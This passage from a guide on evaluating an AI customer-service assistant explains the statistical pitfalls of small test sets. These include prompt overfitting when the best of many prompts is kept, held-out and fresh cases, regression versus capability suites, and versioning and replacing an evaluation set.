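| τ-bench | 278 | 25% | about 70 |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 496 | 90% | about 446 |
| SWE-bench Lite | about 300 | more than 95% | more than 285 |

No fixed percentage works for every benchmark. Even the smallest sufficient run used about 70 tasks, more than the shop has.

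On the two SWE-bench sets, the partial runs seldom gave a wrong verdict, but mostly they gave no verdict at all. With a quarter of the tasks, the rule left 94% of comparisons on SWE-bench Verified unresolved. Requiring a clearer lead helped on SWE-bench Lite, where 35% of the tasks were enough to tell whether one agent beat another by more than 10 points. Running the cheapest tasks first was a poor way to save money. On τ-bench, it cut the cost of running a quarter of the tasks to 11.5% of the full price, but the selected tasks never covered the benchmark's domains properly and led to several wrong verdicts.

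Huang's figures depend heavily on the rules for what counts as a sufficient run. Relaxing the coverage requirement by one task per group made 75% of SWE-bench Lite enough. The τ-bench results come from only four agents. The replay also shuffles existing tasks, so it measures how well part of a benchmark predicts the rest, not how the agents would do on new tasks.

### Chance error and unrepresentative cases

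The intervals and p-values here account only for random variation in which cases were sampled, so they don't correct for test cases that differ systematically from what customers send.

Suppose the assistant handles 60% of real conversations well, but the team writes its test cases as tidy, complete messages, 85% of which the assistant handles well. If it passes 34 of 40 cases, the Wilson interval is 71% to 93%. If it passes 340 of 400, the interval is 81% to 88%. The larger set gives a more precise estimate of the pass rate on tidy messages, but both intervals exclude the 60% rate on real conversations.

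The team deliberately over-represented refunds and attacks in the shop's own set, so version 2's interval of 68% to 91% applies to hypothetical cases with the same mix. Reweighting the results by traffic can't turn the interval into a forecast, because the team didn't draw most of the cases at random. The interval also doesn't account for grading mistakes.

This affects the comparison between versions less, because both were tested on the same unrepresentative mix of cases. The comparison can still mislead if the new prompt helps with the kinds of request that the set over-represents and does harm on those it under-represents. For example, version 2 might fix nine refund cases but handle ordinary delivery questions slightly worse, and the team could easily miss the decline because only 9 of the 40 cases are about order status. The p-value is also valid only if the team tested one new version,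 rather than trying ten and keeping the best.

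## Revising and enlarging the set after first use

The shop's team now edits the prompt, reruns the 40 cases, keeps the edit if the score rises, and repeats this the next day. The score becomes less trustworthy with each round, because the team is choosing prompts by how well those prompts score on these particular cases.

### Why the best of ten prompts looks better than it is

Suppose the team tries ten prompts that all have a true pass rate of 70%. On 40 cases, each score has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or about 7.2 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring prompt should score about 81%. That is 32 or 33 passes, compared with 28 for a typical prompt, and the team would ship it even though it is no better than the other nine.

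*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) uses a common shortcut that replaces the 1.54 with √(2 ln *k*), where *k* is the number of versions tried. For ten prompts this gives 2.15 and a best score of about 86%, which is too high because the shortcut is accurate only when *k* is large.

The 81% figure also overstates the effect, because all ten prompts are tested on the same cases and probably share most of their wording, so they tend to pass and fail together. If their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best prompt's expected score is about 78%.

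Similarity between models' mistakes may help explain why some heavily reused benchmarks have lasted. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Two of the same researchers and two others built a new ImageNet test set and found little or no overfitting to the original after almost a decade of reuse. But the original test set has 50,000 images, and chance variation in scores is about 35 times as large with 40 cases.

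### Prompts fitted to small sets

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions in rounds. Each round produced four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instructions if it scored higher on a fixed set of cases. Hu and Tang then tested the final instructions on 600 cases that had not been used to select them. Scores on the fixed set were 13 to 20 points higher than on these 600 cases when the set had 16 cases, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

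They found the same problem in GEPA, a popular program that improves prompts by having a model reflect on failures. The table compares GEPA's gain on the 16 cases it used to choose a prompt with its gain on the 600 others.

| Task | Starting prompt | Gain on the 16 cases | Gain on the 600 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions | Simple | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Sorting bank customers' messages | Simple | 18.8 | 1.2 |
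| School mathematics | Simple | 6.2 | −0.9 |
| Classifying questions | Already good | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| Sorting bank customers' messages | Already good | 25.0 | 4.1 |

The last two rows are closest to the shop's position after it has fixed the obvious faults. There is little left to gain, so most of any apparent gain is luck. Hu and Tang tested short tasks with fixed answers and did not test agents.

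Other studies found smaller losses. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) ran an optimiser that chose prompts using 14 to 32 cases. Over 17 runs that changed the prompt, scores rose by an average of 7.9 points on those cases and 5.2 points on unseen ones. Giummarra and colleagues got mixed results with one model. One optimiser's edit raised the score by 15.6 points on the 100 cases used for selection but lowered it by 3.2 points on unseen questions, while a different optimiser's gain on mathematics carried over fully.

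A small set can also hide a real difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied at 16 out of 24 on the development cases, then differed by ten cases on a held-out set of 120.

*TextReg* (2026) describes overfitted prompts as growing longer and collecting narrow instructions that suit particular examples. People write such instructions too. "If a customer mentions a coffee machine, hand the order to staff" would fix one of the shop's cases but make the assistant worse for anyone with a broken $30 coffee machine. Rewording the cases can reveal these instructions. If the assistant passes the originals but fails the paraphrases, a symptom Commey also lists, the prompt is probably overfitted to the originals.

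### Held-out cases, fresh cases and a limit on looks

The usual remedy is to hold out some cases that nobody uses while editing the prompt. The shop could set aside 10 of its 40, but a pass rate measured on ten cases is very imprecise. If the assistant passes all ten, the Wilson interval runs from 72% to 100%, and if it passes eight, the interval runs from 49% to 94%. Ten cases would probably be enough to detect a collapse like the one in Commey's experiment, but not to confirm a gain of ten points.

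Scores on a small held-out portion also quickly become inflated if the team uses it to choose between prompts. If the team tried its ten equally good prompts on the ten held-out cases and kept the best, that prompt would score about 90% on average. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) reports a real example from 12 optimiser runs. The candidate prompt that scored best on the test data, out of 5 to 17, beat the one the optimiser had returned by 2.1 points. When the researchers picked the best candidate on half the test data and scored it on the other half, the advantage disappeared.

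The team should choose its candidate before looking at the held-out results. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalise this for larger sets in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*. They fix a shortlist of candidates when the search ends, then repeatedly split a separate pool of cases, using one part of each split to weight the candidates and the other to score them.

Drawing fresh cases for each major decision gives better protection, because no earlier choice can have depended on them. They also reflect what customers are asking now. It takes work, though, because someone who knows the policy has to write the expected behaviour each time. After the decision, the fresh cases can join the development set.

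Hu and Tang scored the first and current instructions on 64 unused cases. The reported gain was then no longer exaggerated on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. With only ten cases, the error on similar tasks would be roughly 14 points. Fresh cases measure progress more accurately, but they don't necessarily lead to better prompts. In one small trial, Hu and Tang drew new cases every round, and the final instructions were no better.

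If fresh cases take too much work to produce, the team can limit how often it uses the held-out ones. According to theory summarised by Mania and colleagues, the error on *n* cases grows like √(log *k* / *n*) if *k* models are fixed before anyone sees the results. If each result can influence the next model, the error can grow like √(*k*/*n*). Going from 10 models to 1,000 multiplies the first error by about 1.7 and the second by ten. The second figure is a worst case that real benchmarks seldom approach, but it is a good reason to keep held-out results away from whoever edits the prompt.

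A sensible limit for the shop is one look at the held-out cases per release, with a log of the date, the version and the decision. If someone reads a held-out failure and changes the prompt to fix it, that case becomes a development case and the team needs a new held-out case. Mitra and Mahmud showed the effect by giving their optimiser the test cases as feedback. It scored 95.3% on them, compared with 73.4% when it had no access to them.

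Requiring a statistically significant gain before keeping any edit can discard too many useful edits. On question classification, editing loops with that rule ended 7 to 12 points below loops that kept every apparent improvement. The shop can keep edits that appear to help and apply its strict test only to releases.

With only 40 cases, the shop should use them all for development and write about 30 new ones before each release. A permanent held-out portion makes more sense once the set has more than 100 cases.

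### Cases the system can't do yet and cases it must keep passing

Anthropic distinguishes capability evaluations, which cover tasks the system still struggles with, from regression evaluations, which check that it can still do what it did before. Capability cases should start with a low pass rate, and regression cases should pass nearly 100% of the time. Descript, which makes video-editing software, runs a separate suite for each.

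The shop can start splitting its cases using the results from its two prompts. The 24 cases that both prompts passed are candidates for the regression group, and the 5 that both failed belong in the capability group. The 11 cases where the results differed need more trials before the shop assigns them to a group.

Anthropic says that capability cases with high pass rates can "graduate" to the regression group, but it doesn't give a threshold. The shop might move a case once it passes all five trials on two successive versions. A case that the assistant handles only 70% of the time would pass all five trials on one version about 17% of the time, but all ten across two versions only about 3% of the time. If a regression case later starts to fail, it should stay in the regression group, because moving it back would hide the decline.

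Even when regression cases pass nearly 100% of the time, a full run can often include a failure. If each of 25 cases passes 98% of the time, about 40% of full runs will have at least one failure. The team should rerun a failed case several times before blaming the latest edit, but it should investigate any wrong payment immediately.

The two groups also need separate scores. If the assistant passes 9 of 16 capability cases and the team then moves four of the passing cases to the other group, the capability score falls from 56% to 42%, though the assistant hasn't changed.

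How often to run a case depends on how much it costs to run and how serious a failure would be. *AI Evals* suggests running a cheap code check on every change, even if it always passes. An expensive model judge that always passes can be run rarely or retired, unless it checks for a serious failure, such as revealing confidential information, in which case it should run before each release.

### Adding new failures without losing the comparison

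The team should add new failures to the set when customers report them or when it finds them in recent logs, which makes the set harder. In an invented example, version 2 of the prompt passes 33 of the original 40 cases, or 82.5%. The team adds ten failures from the logs and writes version 3, which passes 40 of the 50, or 80%. The assistant appears slightly worse, but the second score comes from a harder set.

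To make a fair comparison, the team reruns version 2 on the enlarged set.

| | Original 40 cases | Ten new cases | All 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 2 | 33 | 2 | 35 (70%) |
| Version 3 | 33 | 7 | 40 (80%) |

Version 3 does better than version 2 on the new cases and equally well on the old ones. Version 2 now passes two of the cases it failed in the logs, which suggests those failures were partly chance. The new cases still favour version 3, because the team chose them from version 2's failures and wrote version 3 to fix those failures.

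The team keeps the original 40 cases as a frozen core, so that it can compare many versions on the same cases, and adds new cases to a growing part to keep the set relevant. The core's scores will slowly become too high because the team sees them every day, so the core can't serve as a held-out portion.

Each edition of the set needs a number. The shop could call the first one 1.0, move to 1.1 when it adds cases, and to 2.0 when it changes the core or how the core is scored. It would then report "33 of 40 on set 1.0" instead of just "82.5%". Commey recommends keeping prompts, code and data under version control together. To rerun version 2 of the system, the team needs its prompt, the exact model, the tools and the policy documents. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the team can still rescore stored transcripts but can't try the old version on new cases.

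*AI Evals* treats losing comparability as a minor concern, because a set is meant to provide challenges and those should change with the product. It suggests also using product measures, such as how many customers stay, to follow long-term trends. The shop could track repeat contacts about the same order, but it still needs a like-for-like comparison to choose between two prompts.

### When to replace the set

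When an assistant passes every case in a set, the set can still reveal regressions but can't show improvement. Anthropic calls this saturation and defines it as passing every *solvable* case, so it can happen below 100%. If three of the shop's 40 cases are broken, the score will stop at 37 however good the assistant becomes. *AI Evals* recommends trying to make a saturated test harder before retiring it. For the shop, that could mean replacing "Where is my order?" with a conversation about two late parcels and a partial refund.

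Adding more cases of the same kind may not help. Single-attempt problems used by Qodo, the code-review startup, didn't show Claude Opus 4.5's gains on longer tasks, and more of them would only have measured the same narrow ability more precisely. Qodo's new multi-step tests gave a much clearer picture of progress. If a new model does no better on the shop's set, the team should check whether any cases are long or complicated enough to show a difference.

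Another sign is that customers complain while scores hold steady. The team can turn ten recent complaints into cases and run them. If the assistant fails most of them, the set doesn't cover what is going wrong. If it passes them, the test environment probably differs from the live product, and new cases alone won't fix that.

If the shop changes its rules, for example by raising the refund limit, the team can use the dates and tags in its records to find the affected cases, correct them and start set 2.0. If the assistant takes on a different job, such as selling products, most of the old cases no longer measure what matters, and the team should go back to the coverage grid.
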